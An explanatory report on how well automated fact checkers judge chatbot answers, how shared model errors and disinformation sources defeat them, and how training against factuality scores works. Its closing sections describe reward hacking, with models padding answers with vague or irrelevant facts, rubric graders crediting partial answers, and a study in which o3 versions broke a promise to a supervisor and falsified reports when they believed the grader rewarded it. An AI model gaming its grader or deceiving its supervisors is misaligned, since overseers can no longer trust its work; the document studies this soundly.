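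The students' work also served as a test of the judge, which agreed with them 87.9 per cent of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The OpenAI model agreed with them 84.9 per cent of the time and SAFE 81.8 per cent, while the two students agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. The judge therefore looks nearly as good as a person, but the sample was only about 120 claims from ten answers, all on research questions.

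The two kinds of agreement may not be comparable either. The percentages are consistent with the students agreeing on 99 of 107 claims and the judge matching 87 of those 99. If the researchers calculated them this way, the judge was wrong on about one in eight of the claims that were clear enough for both students to agree on.

### Why agreement can hide missed errors

Agreement scores weight passing a supported claim the same as catching an unsupported one. When most claims are supported, a checker can therefore score well while missing many errors. If 90 per cent of the claims are supported, a program that passes everything agrees with a perfect human checker 90 per cent of the time, but its false support rate is 100 per cent because it passes every unsupported claim.

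*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. People labelled 211 claims according to whether the number could be traced to the right source. A language model given the same evidence agreed with the labels on about 87 per cent of the claims. It was correct on 95 per cent of the 158 traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones (36 per cent). All 19 attributed a number to the wrong source, so anyone who only checked that the number existed could easily miss the mistake.

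SAFE shows a similar contrast across two studies. It agreed with the students on 82 per cent of content decisions, but it passed 66 per cent of the unsupported claims in the EAVer comparison. The questions and labels differ, so the figures don't have to match, but someone who saw only the first would probably expect a much better checker. Fan and colleagues describe both false support and false alarms from their judge, but don't report the share of each. The judge was sometimes too strict about wording, and in one legal case it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited opinion never stated.

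### One long answer, in numbers

Suppose a chatbot's answer contains 40 claims, 4 of them unsupported. Suppose also that a checker has a false support rate of 36 per cent, like EAVer's, and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, which is within the range estimated above.

The checker catches each unsupported claim with a probability of 0.64. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all four is 0.64⁴, or about 17 per cent. On average it catches 2.56 of them and wrongly flags 3.6 of the 36 supported claims, so only about 42 per cent of its 6.16 flags are right. It labels about 87 per cent of the claims correctly, slightly less than a program that passes everything would.

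The check still does some good, since about 4 per cent of the claims that pass are unsupported, compared with 10 per cent of all claims. The usefulness of the flags depends heavily on how many errors there were to begin with.

| Unsupported claims among the 40 | Chance of catching all of them | Share of flags that are right | Unsupported share of the claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 14% | 1% |
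| 4 | 17% | 42% | 4% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 73% | 15% |

As chatbots make fewer errors, a larger share of the checker's warnings are false. Even an answer with 40 correct claims and no errors would get at least one warning about 98.5 per cent of the time, and users who keep finding nothing wrong will presumably stop checking the warnings.

The checker's mistakes may not be independent, because EAVer judges related claims from the same summary and a bad summary can make several verdicts wrong at once. In the extreme case, where the checker catches either all four errors or none, the chance of catching all four rises to 64 per cent. If the mistakes were independent, the checker would need a false support rate of about 1.3 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of catching all four.

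Even when a checker correctly flags a claim as unsupported, the claim may still be true. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a project that had language models write encyclopedia articles, the share of claims confirmed by evidence fell from 94 to 56 per cent as the subjects became more obscure, while the share refuted stayed under 2 per cent. On the more obscure subjects, most flags would fall on claims that had not been refuted.

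### Stricter checkers and second opinions

A developer can make a checker pass fewer unsupported claims by requiring stronger evidence, but this also causes more false alarms. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested open models on scientific claims that the evidence supported, contradicted or left open. By its counts, Qwen3 passed only about 3 per cent of the unsupported claims, but it also answered "not enough evidence" for 34 per cent of the supported ones. Mistral passed about 20 per cent of the unsupported claims.

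With Qwen3's rates, the checker in the 40-claim example would have an 88 per cent chance of catching all four errors. It would flag about 16 claims in total, 12 of them wrongly. That might be acceptable for a drug-dosing tool, since a pharmacist can review 16 claims, but someone asking a chatbot about holiday destinations would probably turn the checker off.

*FactReview* (2026) shows the same trade-off within one system, which checks claims in research papers and can run experiments to test them. The system reached a verdict on 77.6 per cent of claims, with a false support rate of 6.8 per cent. With a more lenient evidence requirement, it reached a verdict on 84.7 per cent, and the false support rate rose to 10.4 per cent. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, had a false support rate of 15.3 per cent on the same papers. This is some evidence of how well a capable agent checks claims,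 but the task is too different from EAVer's to compare the rates directly.

Extra training can ease this trade-off. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of EAVer further on pairs of verdicts that differed only in their label. Its false support rate on the first test set fell from 38.5 to 34.2 per cent, and its overall score rose slightly, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything.

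Another option is to use a second checker. *Beyond fabrication* combined the language model with a strict rule-based checker. On claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable. But the strict checker accepted only about a third of the traceable claims.

Using a second checker also means deciding what to do when the two disagree. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that summarises Reddit posts. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims, flagged 28.8 per cent of them, and a general language model flagged 11.0 per cent. The checkers agreed on about 78 per cent of all claims, mostly because both passed them. Of the claims that at least one checker flagged, only 28 per cent were flagged by both.

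Nobody had labelled those claims by hand, so the study can't show which checker was more accurate. It does show that the choice of checker can more than double the measured error rate. The ranking of subjects varied less, and finance had the highest error rate under both checkers.

Flagging every claim on which two checkers disagree can reduce accuracy. In the study of scientific claims, Qwen3 and a smaller classifier were right 91 per cent of the time when they gave the same verdict. But when the researchers labelled every claim on which they disagreed "not enough evidence", accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on a set in which every claim had a definite answer.

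*GauntletScore* breaks each claim into parts and asks more than one model a separate question about each part. It matches the best published checkers on a standard test, but that test supplies the source document, so it doesn't measure how well a checker can find one.

### Claims that experts find hard

All of these error rates are accurate only if the human labels are right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable human labels are, using research reports written by AI search agents. PhD-level specialists chose reports in their own fields and checked claims from them. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists got only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims right.

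Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80 per cent. If the score counted only whether the specialists accepted or rejected a claim, they must have accepted between about a quarter and a half of the false ones. EAVer missed 36 per cent, which is within that range, though its claims were different and probably easier. An automated checker that misses a third of the errors may therefore be no worse than an unaided expert with limited time.

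The specialists did much better when they reviewed someone else's reasoning. In later rounds, they compared the existing verdict and its evidence with a challenge from an automated checker and chose the stronger case. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the same claims again, but the result suggests that a checker that shows its evidence is more useful than one that only returns a score.

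Huang and colleagues also built a checker that reads the whole report and whole source documents. It was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE on their benchmark. However, automated checkers had helped revise the benchmark's labels, which may have favoured checkers that reason similarly.

*Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, a 2025 dissertation, tested OpenAI Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for many minutes before writing a report, on claims from non-fiction books about history and politics. The claims took several searches to check because the evidence was scattered across sources and often wasn't on Wikipedia. The agent chose the correct verdict from three options for 63.89 per cent of the claims. This is one of the few tests of a leading company's search agent as a fact checker, but the agent is more than a year old, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how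 many of its mistakes were claims wrongly marked as supported.

Ordinary chatbots also struggle to check facts. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of mainstream commercial models and advises particular caution with political claims. The models did better when they had a curated database of evidence. Most of the claims predated the test, so results on breaking news could be worse.

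## What happens when the sources are wrong, missing or out of date?

A checker that searches the web measures whether a claim agrees with the pages it finds. If those pages are wrong, it can give a false claim a perfect score. Adding a second model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. People can investigate a source more thoroughly, but professional fact-checkers publish far fewer checks than users request from chatbots.

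### How a false claim gets full marks

Suppose a hoax article reports that a town has banned bicycles, and gives a date and a councillor's name. A chatbot repeats all three details. The checker finds the article and marks every claim as supported, so the answer's precision is 100 per cent, although none of it is true.

The false support rate excludes this kind of error because it covers only claims that the evidence fails to support. Errors from bad sources are therefore in addition to the 36 per cent that the best checkers missed in the EAVer comparison. Opening the full source, as Fan and colleagues' judge does, wouldn't help either, since the hoax article does support the claims.

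### Planted pages and copied text

Some publishers produce false pages in bulk. *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, by the news-rating company NewsGuard, describes the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. VeriScore collects at most ten search results, so copies of one story could fill the whole list, and a judge model that treated them as separate reports would count one source ten times.

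NewsGuard also tests how often ten leading chatbots repeat false claims about the news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate roughly doubled in a year, after developers gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. According to The Decoder, it rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero. The share of false claims that the chatbots debunked must therefore have risen too, from about 51 to 65 per cent. Some of NewsGuard's prompts imitate users who want a false claim confirmed, so chatbots probably repeat false claims less often when answering ordinary questions.

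Many of the Pravda articles were AI-generated. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. If a website publishes a chatbot's mistake and a second chatbot cites that website, the citation looks like independent confirmation, but the claim still has only one origin.

AI-generated text also appears in corrections. On the social network X, contributors to Community Notes write short notes on misleading posts, and X displays those that other contributors rate as helpful. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that AI programs wrote about 11 per cent of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18 per cent in early January 2026. These notes may well be accurate, but a chatbot that cited one as a human correction would be relying on another model's judgement.

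### What four chat assistants cited

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (October 2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues measured the quality of the sources that chatbots cite and whether the answers match them. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the Russia–Ukraine war and local issues. They put every claim to four assistants in six ways, three as someone checking the claim and three as someone who believed it. They forced the assistants to search the web.

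The researchers rated sources mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 websites, and left unrated sites out of the credibility figures. A judge model then compared each statement in an answer with the sources the assistant cited.

| Assistant | Rated sources that were credible | Rated sources that were low in credibility | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Statements the cited sources supported |
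|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity about 6. Only a small share of GPT-5's sources were disinformation sites, but it cited so many sources that 15 per cent of its conversations included at least one such site. The problem was worst in conversations about the war, where the four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources. Roughly three-quarters of those had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network.

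A grounding score doesn't measure whether the cited sources are reliable. Qwen Chat rarely cited unreliable sites, but in the answers where it did, those sites supported around 60 per cent of the statements. A user who saw links throughout such an answer could easily trust it more than an answer with none.

GPT-5 reasoned at length in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 86 per cent of its rated sources were credible, compared with 70 per cent in the rest. The difference appeared on all five subjects, but GPT-5 selected when to reason at length, so the questions may have differed in other ways. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center test mentioned earlier, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of only 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

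The study's conditions probably favoured the assistants, because reliable evidence against every claim was already online. Both OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89 per cent of conversations. The researchers scored the sources and the support for each statement, but not whether the assistant reached the right verdict.

### Events that are too recent

Nobody may have published a reliable account yet of something that happened an hour ago. During a four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, people who asked chatbots to verify posts encountered more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes similar conditions a month later, when fake footage of strikes and recycled war videos flooded social media.

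A search can also find true reports that seem to support a fake. Journalists at the German broadcaster DW showed Grok, the chatbot built into X, an AI-generated picture of an aircraft hangar fire (*Fact check*, 2025). Grok placed it at several locations, including an airfield in Salisbury, England, and Denver's international airport. Fires or accidents had happened at those places in recent years, so a checker that searched for one of them might have found genuine news coverage and accepted the picture as real.

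Full Fact's August 2026 analysis helps to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that a chatbot fails to use. It tested chatbots on false claims and fake content about subjects such as wars, AI-generated images and royal disputes. When chatbots gave misinformation before Full Fact had written about a claim, there may have been little reliable material to find. But they also gave misinformation after a correction was online. They may have answered without finding the fact check, or found it and given more weight to other pages. Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people, so its results don't show how often chatbots fail on ordinary questions.

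### Facts that have changed

An out-of-date page is harder to filter out than a hoax, because it was often true when someone wrote it. If a country gets a new prime minister, thousands of pages from reputable outlets will still name the old one. Credibility ratings won't filter out these pages, since the outlets deserve their high ratings.

To handle outdated sources, a checker needs the date the claim refers to and the date each source was last correct. The search snippets given to VeriScore's judge may not include a date. Chatbots have the same difficulty when they write answers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports persistent failures on time-sensitive civic facts in five leading models.

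### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

Checking an answer with another company's model may not catch an error, because models are trained on much of the same text. A popular myth or a gap in that text can lead several models to make the same mistake. If both models search the web, they may also use the same inaccurate page.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each one accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

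*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each accept 36 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept about 13 per cent of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written verdicts. At that correlation, both would accept about 19 per cent. The second checker would then catch nearly half of the false claims the first one misses, compared with 64 per cent if their errors were independent.

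The researchers tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half of the claims were false by design, because they came in opposite pairs. The figure should be lower for answers that are mostly right. Choosing models from different developers made little difference. In one version of the test, which read the models' internal activity, doing so cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another version, that share rose slightly.

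Asking models about both a claim and its opposite can expose some shared errors, even when no one knows the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, each must be wrong about one claim. But if they accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. When models judged other models' answers, they overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

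The overlap can be much greater in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

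Different models also invent some of the same details. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of programming answers, found that 55 per cent of the non-existent software modules it recorded came from more than one model. The evidence on stronger models is mixed. *HalluScore* (2026) found that models from the same developer often hallucinate on the same questions, but that GPT-5's hallucinations were fewer and more distinctive.

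Larger panels give diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles a grounding check. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings, because the study deliberately included sentences on which its human annotators disagreed.

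Newer models still fail together on some questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2 per cent). On science questions without answer options, the models all failed on the same 12.7 per cent. If their wrong answers differed, comparing them would reveal the disagreement, but no vote could have produced the right answer.

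### Grok as a fact checker

X users can use Grok as a public fact checker by replying to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts an answer underneath. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a 10 per cent sample of these requests from January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 requests, so users sent roughly 480,000 in two months, or about 8,000 a day.

The median answer took 59 seconds, but human corrections are much slower. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that, for posts from spring 2025, the first Community Note rated "helpful" typically appeared 21 hours after the post, if one appeared at all. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3 per cent of the posts ever displayed a note. Of the 29,294 posts, 55 displayed one before the first request to Grok, so Grok usually answered before X had shown any human-approved correction.

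Grok rarely withheld a verdict for lack of a correction. It declined to judge only about 2 per cent of the posts it answered questions about, though it gave a mixed verdict on another 20 per cent. Only 30.4 per cent of its answers named or linked to a source. Most of the others referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and about one in ten offered no evidence. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the answer alone where the verdict came from in roughly 70 per cent of cases.

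Grok's accuracy is difficult to measure because professional fact-checkers often disagree about the same posts. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5 per cent of ratings for 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 per cent of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study with 188 posts, in which the figures were 57.9 and 59.3 per cent. In that version, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other. But since the fact-checkers disagreed so often, many of the posts probably had no clear verdict, so the comparison is of little use for judging how Grok handles plainly false claims.

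Wack and Warren also asked a model from Perplexity, an AI search company, to judge a sample of the posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. The researchers wanted to test whether Grok simply approves or rejects everything, and this result rules that out. It is weaker evidence that Grok is accurate, because the two models may share errors and can find the same pages.

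The verdicts can change what people believe. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies. But *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), which tested an earlier model on 40 political headlines, half of them true, found that AI fact checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

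The median answer in Bobek and colleagues' data got only 44 views, but Grok may still affect how many corrections people write. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that requests for Community Notes, the number of contributors and the number of notes all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. Other changes on X could have contributed to the decline. If Grok caused it, Grok is reducing the supply of human corrections that it could cite.

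### How people weigh sources, and how much they can check

Fact-checkers learn to "read laterally", which means leaving a post or page to see what reliable sources say about its claims. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who has taught this method for years and sees people doing the opposite with Grok. A lateral reader might look up who runs a website, trace a statistic to the original report, or notice that ten articles copied the same press release. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore have no step for investigating sources this way, although a developer could add one.

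Professional fact-checkers also choose mostly false claims to investigate. Wack and Warren analysed 117,993 English-language reports that 39 organisations published between 1995 and 2025, and only 8 per cent of the verdicts were "true". Grok, which answers whatever users ask, gave "true" in about half of its definite verdicts. A checker that relied on published fact checks would therefore find little to confirm a true claim, and the absence of a fact check wouldn't be evidence either way.

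In two months, X users sent Grok about four times as many requests as the collection's 39 organisations published reports in three decades. The comparison is rough, since some requests concerned the same post and the collection leaves out many organisations and languages. But it also counts only requests that used a few English phrases on one social network, a small part of all chatbot use.

Chatbots can reuse one human fact check for everyone who asks about the same claim, so the value of fact checks to them doesn't depend only on how many fact-checkers can write. But chatbots do depend on the organisations that produce them. Full Fact (2025) warned that fact-checking organisations around the world are under unprecedented pressure and that "many may not survive". If they close, chatbots will have fewer of the sources that OpenAI's models cited in nearly nine out of ten conversations in Vykopal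 and colleagues' study.

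## Can factuality scores train models to be more accurate?

Developers can also use a checker during training, to reward a model for answers that score well. In three experiments with small open models, this cut the error rate by roughly 40 to 55 per cent. Some of the improvement came from models making fewer claims or declining to answer. Models also learned to raise their scores with vague or irrelevant statements. If a checker passes some false claims, training can lead a model to make more claims of that kind.

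### From a verdict to a reward

Most of these experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, the checker scores each one, and the software subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

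Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. They differ from their average of 0.65 by +0.25, +0.05, −0.15 and −0.15, so the first answer gets the largest boost. The boost applies to the whole answer, including any false claim in it. Most versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The finished model can work without the checker, so users don't have to wait for the checker to run.

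If all the answers in a group get the same score, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that this kind of training can improve a model's recall of facts, but works poorly when the model almost never answers correctly before training.

### What the experiments found

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with VeriScore as the checker. VeriScore normally took about two minutes per answer, so scoring the roughly 16,000 answers in the training run one after another would have taken about 22 days. The researchers, mostly from Meta, ran its steps in parallel and got the time below five seconds. Their reward for an answer is

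*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*w*

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims. The last term, *w*, is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. In the main version λ is 0, so there is no separate reward for detail.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B with an all-or-nothing reward instead. An answer gets 1 if a judge model finds no contradiction between it and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. Adding safe facts can't raise the score of an answer that already gets 1. But "I don't know" also gets 1, and so does an answer whose only error is an invented detail that none of the pages mention.

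*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used short questions with known answers, so its checker only had to compare the model's answer with a reference. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, the same rule as AA-Omniscience's net score.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes, the classifiers described earlier that read a network's activations. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims using web search and trained the probes to imitate its verdicts. One probe finds factual claims in the output of Gemma 3 12B, and another estimates whether each claim is false. Gemma then has to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and further probes score the retraction or correction. This scoring cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with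 web search.

| Experiment | Errors | Detail | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Unsupported claims fell from 55% to 32% | Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0 | Not reported |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Incorrect claims in long answers fell from 62% to 38%; wrong short answers fell from 61% to 28% | Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct ones only from 8.8 to 8.6 | 55% and 28% of questions in two short-answer tests |
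| Wei, Yang and colleagues, with retrieved documents | Wrong answers fell from 44% to 19% | Short answers only | Rose from 8% to 24% |
| Prasad and colleagues | 58% fewer false claims | Claims per answer stayed at about 63.5 before corrections | The model retracted 36% of the false claims that the probes caught |

The biographies lost more than half their claims, but nearly all the lost claims were wrong. Incorrect claims fell from about 21 per biography to 5. Abstaining had a larger downside in the short-answer tests, where the model got fewer questions right than before, by about 2 percentage points on one test and 5 on the other.

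Only 10 of Goodfire's 58 points came from the model making fewer errors in its first version of the text. Another 35 came from the model making fewer errors in the rest of an answer after corrections were inserted while it was writing. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. A product that used the trained model without the probes would therefore lose most of the benefit.

Wei, Yang and colleagues found that the effect of training depended on whether the model had documents to read. With documents, accuracy on the main test rose from 49 to 57 per cent. Without them, accuracy fell from 40 to 39 per cent while abstentions rose from 15 to 45 per cent, so the model had mostly learned when not to answer. The method also worked on Llama 3.3 70B, where wrong answers fell from 26 to 17 per cent. None of the four experiments involved training a leading commercial chatbot.

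Rewarding general quality doesn't have the same effect. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for answers that a judge model rated highly overall, the share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 62 to 65 per cent.

### How models game the score

The easiest way to raise precision is to make fewer claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that when the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour was weak, the model wrote overly short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

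Models have also made their claims vaguer. When the same researchers used VeriScore as the reward, the model shifted towards general statements that were trivially true. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score fell only to 53.9.

Another problem is that models sometimes give safe but irrelevant facts. In an early test by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of Wildes's work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers then compared several versions of their reward. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

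| What the reward covers | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

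The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, so a developer who looked only at the factuality scores would have chosen the least helpful model. Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate by 11 points. Giving detail a high weight brought the irrelevant material back. Rewarding precision alone reduced the number of claims per answer from about 46 to 40, although the number of supported claims rose.

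Credit for abstaining also needs tuning. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining earns *a*, answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried four values of *a*:

| Credit for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
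| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the credit from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by fewer than four points. Raising it again to 0.5 removed more right answers than wrong ones.

A checker that marks right answers as wrong also causes problems, because training does little to encourage answers that earn no reward. When the researchers replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined to answer about 96 per cent of questions and got almost none right.

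### False claims that pass the check

A checker that passes false claims creates a more serious problem. Suppose a model doesn't know who designed a bridge and writes four answers under the TruthRL rule. One is "I don't know" and the other three name the wrong person. The checker catches two of the wrong answers but passes the third, so the scores are 0, −1, −1 and +1, with an average of −0.25. Each answer's boost is its score minus that average, so "I don't know" gets 0.25 while the false answer that passed gets 1.25.

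If the checker tends to miss a certain kind of mistake, training will make that kind more common. The false support rate could therefore be higher for a model trained against the checker than the rate measured on ordinary answers, such as EAVer's 36 per cent.

Researchers have observed this with rubrics, lists of points that a good answer should cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging which points each answer met. At regular intervals, a panel of three stronger models checked the points for which the model had just begun to get credit. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early in training and 65 per cent later. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 per cent.

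GPT-4o-mini often gave credit to answers that met only part of a requirement, implied the required claim without stating it, or covered the right topic but missed the specific point. The scores it gave kept rising throughout training, but the trained model's performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent with no upward trend. But when judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers even to those of a model trained with a strong checker. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, because the rubrics mostly rewarded including material.

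Two other papers describe the same pattern. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against lenient checkers while an exact checker scored every output in parallel. In every repeat of the experiment, training on one lenient checker led to a lower true score than training on the exact checker, and another lenient checker lowered the true score further. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell.

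This kind of gaming has been suspected but not shown for checkers that search for evidence, such as VeriScore. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They used VeriScore for both training and evaluation, though with different underlying models, and had no people check the results. If training raised the share of false claims that VeriScore passes, their model could have scored higher without becoming more accurate.

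The gain that Chen, Asai and colleagues report is harder to explain this way, because they used Qwen3-32B to check for contradictions during training but GPT-4.1 models to check for support when evaluating long answers.

Training against probes carries a similar risk, because a model could learn to produce activations that hide its errors. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model. After training, the probes worked about as well on the new model's activations as on the original's, which gave no sign of evasion. The researchers caution that longer training could still lead to it.

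### Whether a model follows its grader

Models can game a score in all these ways without representing the checker, because training reinforces whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour also depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. A model that follows the grader should behave differently in the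 two cases.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the results for an early and a late version:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
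|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports. Later versions also sided more often with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

These results don't show that training against a fact checker makes a model deceptive. The tests didn't involve a fact checker, and the results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The tested versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

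They do show that a model can become more sensitive to its grader's preferences as training continues, even when those conflict with what its developers want. A model trained against a fact checker might likewise learn to be accurate only where it expects the checker to catch mistakes. It would score as well as a model that was accurate everywhere, because the checker would pass its false claims.

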